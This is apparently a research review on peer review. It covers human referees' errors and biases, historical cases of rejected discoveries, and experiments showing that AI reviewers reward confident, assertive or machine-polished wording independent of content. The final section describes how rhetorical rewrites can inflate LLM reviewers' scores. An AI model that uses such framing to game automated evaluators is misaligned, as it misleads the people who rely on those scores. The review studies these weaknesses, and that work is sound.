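| Reject | 117 | 39% | 25% |

Even the reviewers who recommended rejecting the paper reported fewer than half of its major errors, and 68% of all reviewers didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. Reviewers did report major errors more often than minor ones, so they weren't just proofreading. Those who recommended rejection found more errors of both kinds, which makes it hard to tell how much the minor errors influenced their recommendation.

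At the *BMJ*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper the journal had accepted. The 221 reviewers who responded mentioned two of them on average. Hiding the authors' names didn't help reviewers find more, though it may make them fairer.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect*, found that training made only a slight difference to how many errors reviewers caught. They sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers three papers in succession, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 major errors in the first paper, before any training, and 3.0 in the third.

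At the first of those rates, 29%, three reviewers working independently would all miss about 36% of the major errors. They would probably miss more in practice, since some errors are hard for everyone to spot. However, a reviewer who has found one fatal flaw may not bother to list the others, so the counts may understate what reviewers noticed. All three experiments are also at least 18 years old and come from clinical medicine.

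### Unwelcome results and new ideas

Mahoney's experiment shows that referees may also look harder for errors in papers they disagree with. He recruited reviewers from the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which promoted using rewards to change behaviour, and sent them a report of an invented experiment. It tested whether rewarding children for solving puzzles reduces their interest once the rewards stop. The introduction and methods were the same in every copy. In one version the rewards did not reduce the children's interest, which was presumably what the reviewers believed. In another, Mahoney swapped the labels on two curves so that the rewards did reduce it.

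On a scale from 0 to 6, reviewers rated the methods at 4.2 when the results were welcome and 2.4 when they weren't. Their recommendations averaged 3.2 and 1.8, respectively. One reviewer called the welcome version "a very fine study", while another wrote that the unwelcome one had so many problems it was hard to know where to begin. A third group, who saw no results, made recommendations about as favourable as those for the welcome version.

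The manuscript also contained a superficial error that Mahoney hadn't planned, a typo in the number of children. It described eight children divided into groups of three, which is impossible, while the table of results showed the intended twelve. Of the reviewers who saw welcome results, 25% pointed out the contradiction, compared with 71% of those who saw unwelcome ones. If the pattern is real, reviewers notice slips more when they already dislike the claim, so a long list of small errors may partly reflect how hard they were looking.

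But the percentages stand for 3 of 12 reviewers and 10 of 14, and the difference is barely statistically significant. Two other groups saw ambiguous results, which the discussion interpreted as supporting the reviewers' views in one group and contradicting them in the other. These reviewers noticed the error more often when the discussion *agreed* with them (54%, against 29%), which doesn't fit the explanation. Both comparisons are weak evidence.

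The main result, the lower ratings for unwelcome findings, is more reliable because Mahoney planned to test it and it appeared in several ratings. But it comes from one study of one topic, with 12 to 14 reviewers per group. Some of the reviewers' doubt may also have been reasonable, since a specialist with good grounds for believing a theory should suspect a hidden flaw in a study that contradicts it. But a reviewer who suspects one should report that the result is surprising and ask for a replication. Mahoney's reviewers gave the same methods a lower rating when the findings were unwelcome.

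In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) studied how evaluators scored novel ideas in 150 grant proposals at a medical school. They randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 researchers, which produced 2,130 scores. Highly novel proposals got lower scores, as did proposals close to the evaluator's own field. Because the assignment was random, the low scores can't be explained by hostile evaluators choosing the novel proposals. But the scores weren't necessarily mistakes. The experimenters measured novelty by unusual combinations of keywords and had no independent measure of which ideas were good, so many of the novel proposals may have been worse.

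Siler, Lee and Bero (2015), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Scientific Gatekeeping*, tracked 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, of which 808 were eventually published. The three journals had rejected all of the 14 most cited, 12 of them without sending them to referees. But the journals accepted only about 6% of submissions, and a lottery with that acceptance rate would have rejected all 14 about 40% of the time. On average, the papers that editors and referees preferred received more citations, so the journals had some skill, though apparently not at spotting the most influential work. Citations measure influence, not truth, and the authors may have improved the rejected papers before publishing them elsewhere.

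### How strong the evidence is

| Finding about human reviewers | Support |
| --- | --- |
| They often disagree about the same paper | Strong: two large NeurIPS experiments and consistent results elsewhere |
| They miss most planted errors | Strong for medical journals: three experiments with hundreds of reviewers |
| They favour famous authors | Good: a large effect in Huber and colleagues' experiment and similar results elsewhere, though the size is uncertain |
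| They penalise unknown authors | Moderate: a clear effect for one paper, which shrinks when reviewers know the name before they accept |
| They favour well-written papers | Moderate: one sound experiment with very quick reviews |
| They penalise non-standard English when the content is equally clear | Weak: one small experiment with a faulty survey |
| They penalise highly novel proposals | Moderate: one large experiment, which can't show that the penalty was undeserved |
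| They rate the same methods lower when the results are unwelcome | Suggestive: one small experiment from 1977 |
| They notice more slips in papers they disagree with | Very weak: an unplanned comparison of 26 reviewers |

The findings closest to an outsider's situation have the weakest support. No experiment here gave referees an unconventional claim by an unknown author, with and without typos, and measured how the typos changed the verdict. The better-supported findings show that human reviewers favour famous authors and miss most of the serious errors, so an AI reviewer that reproduced their verdicts perfectly would do the same.

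## Rejected discoveries and the errors they contained

People who think reviewers are too hard on outsiders usually point to past claims that experts rejected or ignored and that turned out to be right. The table lists five of these, followed by two claims that failed.

| Case | Main claim | Faults | Did the claim depend on them? | What settled it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ramanujan, 1912–13 | Dozens of new formulas | Unexplained terms, missing proofs, some false results | A few formulas did, most didn't | Mathematicians proved or refuted the formulas one by one |
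| Heegner, 1952 | A complete list of certain number systems | A supposed gap in the proof | No, others could fill the gap | Independent proofs, then a second look at his |
| De Branges, 1984 | The Bieberbach conjecture | A long first version, and the author's past mistakes | No | A seminar that read the whole proof |
| Royen, 2014 | The Gaussian correlation inequality | Typed in Word, obscure journal, skipped details | No | Experts read it, and two of them rewrote it |
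| Wegener, from 1912 | The continents have drifted apart | A rate far too high and no adequate mechanism | No, but his account of how they moved did | Magnetic evidence from rocks and the sea floor |
| LK-99, 2023 | A room-temperature superconductor | Typos and rough figures; impure samples | Not on the typos, but on the impurity | Tests of the impurity and of pure crystals |
| Deolalikar, 2010 | P and NP differ | Gaps in the logic | Yes | Experts found that the argument proved too much |

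With Heegner, de Branges and Royen, many specialists found the theorem itself plausible. They doubted that this particular author had proved it.

### Ramanujan's letters

In 1912 Srinivasa Ramanujan was a clerk at the Madras Port Trust who had failed his college examinations. A professor at the city's engineering college sent some of his work to M. J. M. Hill, a mathematician in London. Hill (1912) answered that Ramanujan had fallen into the "pitfalls" of divergent series, because he gave finite sums for three series whose sums were infinite. Hill also complained that a printed paper of Ramanujan's used unexplained symbols and referred to a section 12 that didn't exist.

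The missing section is a superficial error, but the sums look like a decisive one. Ramanujan later described one of them as 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + … = −1/12. Hill was right in the ordinary sense of "sum". However, the series 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … has a finite sum whenever *s* is greater than 1, and mathematicians have a standard way of extending the resulting function to other values of *s*. At *s* = −1, where the terms become 1, 2, 3, …, the extended function equals −1/12. Ramanujan had his own theory for assigning such values but hadn't explained it. Hill could have cleared this up by asking Ramanujan what he meant by a sum.

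Hill couldn't study the results in detail, according to *Letter of M.J.M. Hill to C.L.T. Griffith*, on the website of IMSc, an institute in Chennai. But he explained how to submit a paper to the London Mathematical Society and promised to look again when he had time, so it would be unfair to call his letter a rejection.

In January 1913 Ramanujan wrote to G. H. Hardy at Cambridge, enclosing pages of formulas without proofs. Hardy's obituary of him, *Srinivasa Ramanujan* (1921), quotes an Indian friend who recalled that an editor had returned one article more than once because ordinary readers could hardly follow it. Hardy also suspected that friends had helped with the English in the letters, but this didn't trouble him because "it was the mathematics that mattered".

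Hardy and his colleague J. E. Littlewood went through the formulas one evening after dinner and, according to IMSc, decided before midnight that the writer was a genius. In *Ramanujan*, Hardy (1940) reconstructs the judgment from a sample of 15 formulas. He recognised a few, including a classical result of Laplace's and one that had appeared in a 1907 paper. He proved two of the integrals, with more trouble than he had expected. Three formulas about continued fractions (fractions nested inside fractions without end) were completely beyond him, but he concluded that they must be true because nobody could have had the imagination to invent them. He also considered fraud, but dismissed it because "great mathematicians are commoner than thieves or humbugs of such incredible skill".

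That is an argument from base rates, and it is weaker now that a language model can produce thousands of sophisticated-looking formulas. An AI reviewer shouldn't trust a formula on the grounds that it looks too strange to have been invented. But checking has also become easier. Wolfram reports in *Who Was Ramanujan?* that software can now test the letter's formulas numerically, and that essentially all of them are correct.

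"Essentially" matters here. Hardy describes one formula in his sample as false and another as misleading. The false one is about the series 1/(1 − 2*x* + 2*x*⁴ − 2*x*⁹ + …). Ramanujan claimed that the coefficient of *x*ⁿ is the whole number nearest to

(1/4*n*) × (cosh π√*n* − (sinh π√*n*)/(π√*n*))

The formula gives the right answer for every *n* from 1 to 19. At *n* = 20 it gives about 7,336.52, which rounds to 7,337, but the true coefficient is 7,336. A reviewer who tested only the first ten cases would have missed the error. It disproves this claim but doesn't affect the other 14. It also eventually led to Hardy and Ramanujan's joint work on partitions, the ways of writing a number as a sum.

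Ramanujan claimed to have an expression for the number of primes below *x* with a negligible error, but his proofs and many of his results on primes were wrong. In *Hardy to Ramanujan*, Hardy went through the argument step by step. He accepted one step as correct, called another true but unproved, and wrote that no theorem he knew justified a third. He told Ramanujan that with so many gaps, it was no wonder the result was wrong. But he added that Ramanujan's work on continued fractions involved quite different difficulties, and that he had no reason to doubt it.

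Others separated Ramanujan's talent from the reliability of his results. Walker (1913), in *Gilbert T. Walker to Francis Dewsbury*, judged his work to be as original as a Cambridge fellow's but not precise or complete enough to accept as it stood. Walker headed India's Meteorological Department, and his support helped Ramanujan get a research studentship. Neville (1914), in *E.H. Neville to Dewsbury*, was certain of Ramanujan's genius after meeting him, but advised treating all his results with some suspicion until someone derived them independently.

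### Three proofs that few people wanted to check

Kurt Heegner worked on the *class number one problem*, which concerns unique factorisation, the property that a number splits into primes in only one way. Ordinary whole numbers have this property, but it fails if we add √−5 to them, because 6 then equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). Around 1800, Carl Friedrich Gauss made a conjecture equivalent to saying that exactly nine number systems built from the square root of a negative number keep unique factorisation. These use the square roots of −1, −2, −3, −7, −11, −19, −43, −67 and −163.

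Heegner published a proof in 1952. Patterson's *The life of Kurt Heegner* describes him as a private scholar who also worked on electronic engineering and never held a university post. Mathematicians didn't accept the proof because, in the usual account, one step seemed to rely on an unproved claim in an old algebra textbook by Heinrich Weber. Heegner died in 1965. The next year Harold Stark and Alan Baker each proved the same result, and mathematicians then reread Heegner's paper and found it sound.

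The encyclopedia article *Stark–Heegner theorem* says, slightly more cautiously, that Heegner had "essentially" proved the result and that Stark later worked out what the gap was. On either account, any error was confined to one part of the proof. Neglecting the work also meant missing more than one theorem, because Bryan Birch developed Heegner's ideas into a tool that number theorists still use.

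Louis de Branges had an easier time in 1984, when he announced a proof of the Bieberbach conjecture. The conjecture concerns functions *f*(*z*) = *z* + *a*₂*z*² + *a*₃*z*³ + … that never take the same value twice for complex numbers *z* within distance 1 of zero. It says that the coefficient *a*ₙ is never larger in size than *n*. In 68 years, mathematicians had proved this only up to *a*₆.

De Branges was an established mathematician, a Purdue University professor with more than 60 research articles, but he had made mistakes before. According to BookOfProofs' *De Bourcia, Louis de Branges*, he gave an incorrect proof of a different conjecture in 1964. Other people had announced false proofs of Bieberbach's conjecture, and according to Purdue News' *Purdue Professor Solves 68-Year-Old Math Problem* (1984), people generally expected someone to find a subtle error in his proof too. The first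 version of his proof was also long, as Zorn (1986) notes in *The Bieberbach Conjecture*.

None of these was a fault in the argument. De Branges had reduced the conjecture to an inequality between certain special functions, and his colleague Walter Gautschi tested it on a computer. If the rest of the argument was right, the results proved the conjecture for the first 30 coefficients. Gautschi then asked Richard Askey about the inequality, which Askey and George Gasper had proved in 1976 for unrelated reasons.

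During a visit to the Soviet Union, de Branges went through the proof with a seminar in Leningrad, in five sessions in April and May that lasted late into the evening. His published paper, *A proof of the Bieberbach conjecture* (1985), thanks one member for spending the three weeks before his arrival presenting an earlier paper of his. Another member, I. M. Milin, had helped formulate the stronger conjecture that de Branges proved. Two members wrote reports confirming the proof, and the published version runs to 16 pages.

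He didn't get the same attention for his later work on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Karl Sabbagh wrote in the London Review of Books that there was no evidence that any mathematician had read the paper. BookOfProofs reports that most mathematicians doubt the proof, but if they haven't read it, they are judging its author's record.

Thomas Royen's 2014 proof is probably the closest of the three to a case of experts dismissing a claim for how it looked. Royen was a 67-year-old retired statistician from a small technical university. The *Gaussian correlation inequality* says, roughly, that if darts land in a bell-curve pattern around a target, and two shapes without dents are both symmetric about its centre, then

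chance of hitting both ≥ chance of hitting the first × chance of hitting the second

Experts had tried to prove this for decades, and some had come to suspect that it was false.

Royen (2014), in *A simple proof of the Gaussian correlation conjecture*, splits the variables into two groups and multiplies the correlations between the groups by a number τ between 0 and 1. At τ = 0 the groups are independent, so the joint probability equals the product on the right side of the inequality, and at τ = 1 it equals the left side. Royen proves that the derivative of this probability is positive, so the probability rises with τ. Donald Richards, who had worked on the problem for 30 years, told Quanta Magazine that he saw at once that Royen had solved it (*A Long-Sought Proof, Found and Almost Lost*, 2017).

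Hardly anyone else read the proof. Royen, who didn't know LaTeX, typed it in Microsoft Word and published it in the *Far East Journal of Theoretical Statistics*, which few experts knew and which listed him as an editor. StatsChat's *Briefly* (2017) calls the short proof, the elementary methods, Word and the journal "genuinely reasonable filters" for deciding what to read, but says they all gave the wrong answer here.

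Royen's use of Word was probably not the main obstacle. Richards helped him retype the paper in LaTeX, and the experts they contacted still seemed dismissive. Several people had already circulated false proofs. Bo'az Klartag, a mathematician in Israel, received three purported proofs in one email, including Royen's. He checked one, found a mistake and set the other two aside for lack of time. His decision was understandable, but an error in one author's proof is very weak evidence that another author's proof is wrong.

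Royen's paper did have a fault that affected readers. In *Royen's proof of the Gaussian correlation inequality*, Latała and Matlak (2015) found it "not too easy to follow", partly because it covered a more general class of distributions and left some calculations to the reader. They presented the proof for the original problem only and filled in details, which brought it to wider notice.

Their paper also contains a slip. The abstract correctly says that the two sets must be convex, meaning without dents, but the main theorem requires only "closed symmetric sets". As printed, the theorem is false. For example, on a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, one set could be the points within 1 of zero and the other the points at least 2 from zero. A dart can't land in both, so the chance of hitting both is 0, but the product of the separate chances is about 0.03. The proof uses only convex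 sets, so adding the word "convex" repairs the statement, as with the *Annals of Mathematics* theorems that lacked a trivial assumption.

### Wegener's critics had a point

Alfred Wegener, a meteorologist, argued from 1912 that the continents had once been joined and had since drifted apart. He pointed to coastlines that fit together, rock formations that continue on the other side of an ocean, fossils of the same land species on separate continents, and traces of ancient glaciers in places that are now hot. He was an outsider in geology, but his critics also had other objections.

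One of Wegener's errors was the speed of continental drift. He concluded from longitude measurements too inaccurate for the purpose that Greenland was moving away from Europe at more than ten metres a year. The North Atlantic actually widens by about two centimetres a year, so his estimate was hundreds of times too high. At ten metres a year, an ocean 3,000 kilometres wide would open in 300,000 years instead of the 150 million it takes at two centimetres.

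The other problem was Wegener's explanation of why the continents moved. He suggested that tides and forces from the Earth's rotation pushed them along, but the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys correctly calculated that these were far too weak. Wegener also pictured the continents ploughing through the ocean floor, but rock is too strong for that.

These were real scientific faults, and each refuted something Wegener claimed. But his main claim, that the continents had moved, rested on the fossils, rocks and coastlines, and that evidence didn't depend on the speed or the cause. Similarly, doctors knew for decades that aspirin relieved pain before anyone knew how. A missing mechanism still makes a surprising claim less likely, and it was reasonable for geologists in the 1920s to want more evidence. But many of them explained the fossils by land bridges that had later sunk into the ocean. Wegener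 objected, with good reason, that continental rock is lighter than the rock beneath it, so it shouldn't sink.

Wegener died in 1930. In the 1950s, researchers used the magnetism preserved in old rocks to work out where continents had been when the rocks formed. In the 1960s, they found matching magnetic stripes on either side of the mid-ocean ridges, where new sea floor forms and spreads outwards. Continents turned out to ride on moving plates that include the ocean floor, which removed the objection that they could not plough through it. Plate tectonics kept Wegener's conclusion that continents move but replaced his explanation of how they do.

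### Two claims that failed

In July 2023 a group of mostly South Korean researchers posted two preprints about LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen. They claimed it was a superconductor at room temperature and ordinary pressure, meaning that it carried current without resistance. Nobody had established superconductivity under those conditions in any material.

*Too many typos for superconductivity?*, which Malinowski wrote before the refutation, describes scientists mocking the preprint on social media. Its figures said "Volt" instead of "voltage", an X-ray plot was badly squashed, the text switched languages and the document was in Word. Malinowski was uncomfortable that so many scientists treated these flaws as proof that the paper was wrong. He thought a much better objection was that the magnetisation curves didn't show the abrupt change that a superconductor should.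 He also weighed the claim's chance of being right against its value. In his view, the typos made an unlikely claim very unlikely, but a room-temperature superconductor would be so important that people should still check.

Within about a month, other researchers had explained the LK-99 result. The samples contained copper sulfide as an impurity. The preprint reported a sharp drop in resistance at about 105°C, which the chemist Prashant Jain recognised as roughly the temperature at which copper sulfide changes its structure. A team in Beijing measured copper sulfide and found a similar drop. Researchers at a Max Planck institute in Stuttgart grew crystals of LK-99 without the impurity, and these were insulators.

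The people who laughed at the typos were right that the claim was false, which may well have strengthened their belief that typos are good evidence against a claim. But the refutation didn't depend on the typos. The squashed plot was at least worth complaining about, since X-ray data are one of the main ways to detect an impurity, though the useful response was to ask for the data.

In August 2010 Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, circulated a much better-looking paper, about 100 typeset pages claiming to prove that P and NP differ. It would have passed the typesetting test on Aaronson's screening list. According to experimentalmath.info, people took the proof seriously partly because Deolalikar knew the field well. Aaronson promised to add $200,000 of his own money to the prize if the proof held up, although he hadn't yet found an error.

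Other specialists, working together on blogs and a shared website, found errors within days. Deolalikar's argument relied on the fact that in some hard versions of SAT (like 3SAT, but with longer conditions allowed), the solutions fall into many widely separated clusters. He argued that no fast algorithm could solve problems with this structure. But a related problem called XORSAT, in which each condition says whether an odd or even number of its variables must be true, has solutions that cluster in the same way, and computers solve it quickly with the method schoolchildren learn for simultaneous equations. The argument seemed to prove XORSAT hard as well, so it had to contain an error.

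Neil Immerman, an expert in the branch of logic that Deolalikar had used, found a decisive error. The logical part of the proof covered only a restricted class of fast computations, but the claim was about all fast computations.

### Why these stories can't supply a base rate

In *Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery* (1961), the sociologist Bernard Barber collected many more examples of correct claims that scientists resisted. He traced the resistance to causes such as existing theories, preferred methods, religious ideas and the discoverer's standing. In one example, the eminent physicist Lord Rayleigh submitted a paper to the British Association, but his name was missing from it. The committee rejected the paper as the work of a crank, then found merit in it after learning who had written it.

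Juan Miguel Campanario's *Rejecting and Resisting Nobel Class Discoveries* (2009) discusses 19 future Nobel laureates whose discoveries met resistance from other scientists, and 24 who had trouble with editors or referees over work that later won them the prize. In a well-known case of this kind, Rosalyn Yalow and Solomon Berson found that patients treated with insulin develop antibodies to it. Referees objected, and a journal published the paper, with the same data, only after the phrase "insulin antibody" was removed from the title.

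Barber and Campanario show that experts sometimes resist correct claims, including very important ones. They don't show how often a rejected claim is correct, because they started from claims already known to be correct. Calculating that rate would require the number of rejected claims that were correct and the total number rejected, and neither is known. Most wrong claims leave no record once their authors give up, and correct claims that nobody took up go uncounted too. Heegner was vindicated after two other people had solved his problem, and without them his paper might still count as a failed attempt.

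In the invented scenarios below, historians find the same 50 stories of neglected genius each time.

| Rejected claims | Right ones among them | Share of right ones later recognised | Stories | Base rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 50% | 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 1% | 50 | 1 in 200 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 50% | 50 | 1 in 100 |

We can't tell from the stories alone which row describes the world. Forgotten failures make the base rate look higher than it is, and correct claims that nobody has recognized make it look lower, so we don't know the direction of the bias. The 5% ceiling that experimentalmath.info puts on big proofs from unlikely sources is no more reliable, because it is described there as a presumption and isn't based on a count of cases.

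The same problem affects any lesson about typos. People retell the story of Royen typing his proof in Word because the proof was right. If other proofs typed in Word were wrong, nobody wrote articles about them. A usable estimate would need a complete set of claims, fixed in advance, such as everything a journal received in one year, and experts would have to check a random sample of them. Siler, Lee and Bero followed a complete set of medical manuscripts, but they counted citations, which don't show whether a paper was right.

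### Which checks worked

The cases are more useful as evidence about methods, because a check that exposed an error or confirmed a proof did so regardless of how the case was chosen. In all seven, evidence about the thing the claim rested on settled the matter. In most of them that evidence came fairly quickly once the right person looked, and the long delays were mostly because people hadn't started checking. Richards needed one look at Royen's proof, and the Leningrad seminar needed five evenings.

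Numerical tests took little effort and were better at finding errors than at establishing a general claim. Gautschi's computation encouraged de Branges but couldn't have covered infinitely many coefficients. Ramanujan's false formula passes 19 tests. Hardy gives a more extreme example, a conjecture that a certain formula always overestimates the number of primes below *x*. Gauss thought it very probable, and it held for every value anyone had computed, up to a billion. Littlewood proved that it fails infinitely often. An AI reviewer that has tested a formula should therefore report how many cases it tried and whether it also has a proof.

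Critics could test Deolalikar's argument effectively by looking for a case where it gave a false result, without first finding the faulty step. The equivalent for LK-99 was to test the suspected cause of the effect separately from the compound. Each check began with a specific alternative, that the argument might also cover an easy problem or that the impurity might be responsible. A reviewer who only asked whether the paper seemed convincing would have had no reason to try either check.

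Contact with the author helped too. De Branges was at the seminar to answer questions. Ramanujan could respond to Hardy's request for proofs, though incompletely, and Richards's suggestions made Royen's paper easier to read. Hardy's letter is probably the best model for a reviewer's report, because in it he told Ramanujan which step failed and which of his other results were unaffected.

No check available in 1915 could have settled Wegener's claim that the continents had moved. The magnetic evidence didn't exist, and nobody could measure a drift of two centimetres a year. A careful reviewer could have reported that the proposed forces were too weak, that the estimated speed rested on poor measurements, and that the matching fossils and rocks still needed an explanation. The reviewer would have had to leave the claim itself open, noting that accurate measurements of the continents' positions,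 repeated over many years, could decide it.

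## How AI reviewers react to wording and author identity

Researchers have tested whether wording and author identity affect AI reviewers' scores by changing how a paper reads, or whose name is on it, while leaving the research the same. Confident wording makes a substantial difference to the scores, a prestigious affiliation usually makes a small one, and sophisticated vocabulary makes almost none.

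### One paper in several versions

In most of the wording experiments, a language model rewrites a real paper in two opposite styles, with instructions to keep the methods, results and claims the same. An AI reviewer scores each of these *content-preserving rewrites* in a separate session, without being told about the other. As in the experiments on human referees, a consistent difference in scores should come from the wording. A *decision flip* occurs when the two versions fall on opposite sides of the acceptance threshold.

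Comparing scores for a paper and its rewrite can mislead if the rewrite changes the content, for instance by dropping an important qualification. Models also score identical text differently from one session to the next. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had six models review ten papers ten times each. The standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically differ from their average, ranged from 0.48 points on a ten-point scale for GPT-5.5 to 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. If Gemini gives one version a 5 and the other a 4, the difference may well be due to chance, so these experiments need many papers to detect an effect of half a point.

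### Confident and hedged wording

In their main experiment, Macharla Vasu and colleagues used 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, half accepted and half rejected, spread evenly over 21 subject areas. Claude Opus 5 wrote a confident version and a hedged version of each paper. Hedges, such as "may" and "suggests", weaken an author's commitment to a claim, while boosters, such as "clearly" and "demonstrates", strengthen it. For example, "is challenging" became "appears challenging" in the hedged version and "poses a clear methodological challenge" in the confident one.

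| AI reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher | Accepted only when confident | Accepted only when hedged | Average gap in points | Standard deviation on identical text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% | 0.22 | 1.24 |
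| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% | 0.78 | 0.85 |

All six models gave the higher score to the confident version more often than to the hedged one, from 1.3 times as often for Gemini to 7.0 times as often for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the remaining pairs, the two versions tied. None of the six results is likely to be due to chance.

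Noise alone causes some decisions to flip. Gemini's decisions flipped in one direction or the other for 25% of the papers, but they also flipped for 22% when it compared two styles of English that made no difference to its average score. The imbalance between the two directions is therefore more informative than the total number of flips. For Gemini, the imbalance is 5 percentage points. For Sonnet 4.6 it is 18, so the model would accept about 180 fewer out of 1,000 similar papers if all of them were heavily hedged. Gemma's and Qwen's decisions almost never flipped, but only because both models scored nearly every paper well above the threshold of 4.5.

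Of the three models the researchers compared, Sonnet 4.6 also gave the scores closest to those of human reviewers. It agreed with the human average slightly better than a single human reviewer did. A conference that chose its AI reviewer by agreement with past human scores could easily have picked the model with the strongest preference for confident prose.

The models seem mostly to penalize tentative wording rather than reward confident wording. The original papers contained 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the hedged versions 13.6. All six models scored the hedged version below the original. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemma scored the confident version above the original, while Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini scored it below.

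A follow-up with GPT-5.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini changed hedges and boosters separately. Adding hedges to the confident version, up to 7 per 1,000 words, lowered the scores from all three models. Removing boosters from that version clearly changed only Sonnet 4.6's scores. Adding boosters to the hedged version lowered the scores further, but a program inserted the words by rule, which may have made some sentences awkward.

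All six models gave the confident version better marks for evidence than the hedged version, although both contained the same tables and sample sizes, which the reviewer could read. This was a mistake about the research, even if hedging can be a fair reason to mark a paper down in other respects. A hedged sentence does claim less, and a reviewer might reason that authors know their own data best, so their doubts are informative. An automatic test of factual consistency also rated the hedged versions somewhat less faithful to the originals than the other rewrites.

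### Fluent English, with or without a wide vocabulary

The same experiment compared English typical of native speakers with English typical of skilled non-native writers. The native-like version used a wider vocabulary and more varied sentences, while the other reused a smaller set of academic phrases. None of the six models gave significantly different overall scores to the two versions. Four rated the native-like version higher for clarity, which seems fair.

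The versions differed only subtly, with more than half of the sentences identical to the original, so Macharla Vasu and colleagues also checked that the models could tell them apart. When instructed to give substantial weight to style, GPT-5.5 gave the native-like version the higher score 6.8 times as often as the other version, and Sonnet 4.6 did so 4.3 times as often. Without that instruction, the differences had no measurable effect on the overall score.

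Confidence also mattered more than vocabulary when the researchers compared the two directly. Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident, non-native-like version of a paper higher than the hedged, native-like version in 24% of cases, and lower in 4%.

None of this evidence shows how AI reviewers react to typos. The instructions for the non-native version ruled out spelling mistakes, obvious grammatical errors and unnatural word order, so both versions were in correct, publishable English. The result is reassuring for a careful scientist who writes in a second language, but it doesn't cover an outsider who writes "placbo" or leaves out articles. Testing that would require an experiment that deliberately adds such errors.

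### Which kinds of framing matter

*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six aspects of presentation separately, using 120 ICLR 2026 submissions, 20 from each of six bands of human scores. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, rewrote every paper once favourably and once unfavourably on each aspect. They also produced some versions that combined aspects, for a total of 4,080 rewrites. Five AI reviewers scored the rewrites, and the table gives the average change in score from the original on a ten-point scale.

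| What the rewrite changed | Favourable version | Unfavourable version | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emphasis on the paper's quantitative results | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Assertiveness about claims and novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Breadth of the stated scope | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Prominence of the list of contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Formality of the technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
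| Sophistication of vocabulary and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

The first three aspects also changed how often a paper scored 6 or more, by 13, 12 and 9 percentage points respectively. Vocabulary and sentence structure had almost no effect. This agrees with the result for native-like English, even though most of the models were different.

For novelty and scope, most of the gap came from score losses in the unfavourable version. For scope, that version tied its statements more closely to the settings in which the authors had tested their method, which is often more accurate. An author who reports only that a method worked on three datasets can expect a lower score than one who describes the same result in more general terms. Asking the reviewers to be stricter didn't consistently reduce these effects.

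The rewrites preserved content less strictly than those in the previous experiment, because the rewriting models could reorganise the text, edit captions and tables, and change the interpretation of the results. If a rewrite makes a real comparison easier to find, the higher score may be partly deserved. A smaller experiment in *Surface or Substance?* (Al-Amodi, 2026) has the same problem. GPT-4o-mini scored abstracts about 2 points out of 100 lower when their numbers were removed, but an abstract without numbers is less informative.

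In Li and colleagues' data, papers that an AI reviewer had first scored between 1 and 3 tended to score higher after rewriting, even in versions meant to make them look worse, and papers first scored 8 or above tended to score lower. Noise probably explains part of this, because the researchers mostly collected one review per version, and an unusually low score is likely to be followed by a higher one even if the paper hasn't changed. An author who rewrites a rejected paper and gets a better score from the same AI reviewer therefore can't conclude that the rewriting helped.

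The effect of favourable wording varied with the rewriting model and the reviewer. Combining all six favourable directions raised scores by 0.38 on average when Opus 4.8 did the rewriting, but by only 0.03 when GPT-5.5 did. One reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5, scored rewritten papers slightly lower on average than the originals.

### Text that a machine wrote or polished

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary automated rewriting, without isolating any single feature of style. Models rewrote 60 ICLR 2026 papers with no human oversight and no new experiments. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points out of ten across 24 combinations of prompt, rewriting model and reviewing model. Rewriting a paper cost about 25 cents.

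Some of the rewrites went beyond style and added interpretations that the experiments didn't support. The gain of 0.45 points therefore includes some reward for invented content, which is worse than rewarding style. The rewrites also used both hedges and emphatic words, such as "strong" and "robust", more often than the originals. The increase in hedges seems inconsistent with the penalty for hedging, but it was modest, and the many other changes in the rewrites may have outweighed it.

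GPT models did all the rewriting, and GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores for the rewritten papers more than Claude did. Baumann and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models favour text resembling their own. They also found that rewriting made the papers more alike. They worry that authors will converge on whatever style AI reviewers reward, to the detriment of unconventional work.

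*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) paired 100 ICLR papers by human authors with papers that a DeepSeek-based system had written on the same topics. The AI reviewer scored the machine-written paper higher in 66% of the pairs and the human-written one higher in 26%. It would have accepted 78% of the machine-written papers and 49% of the human-written ones. The same model family wrote and reviewed these papers, but the preference also appeared with GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 as reviewers.

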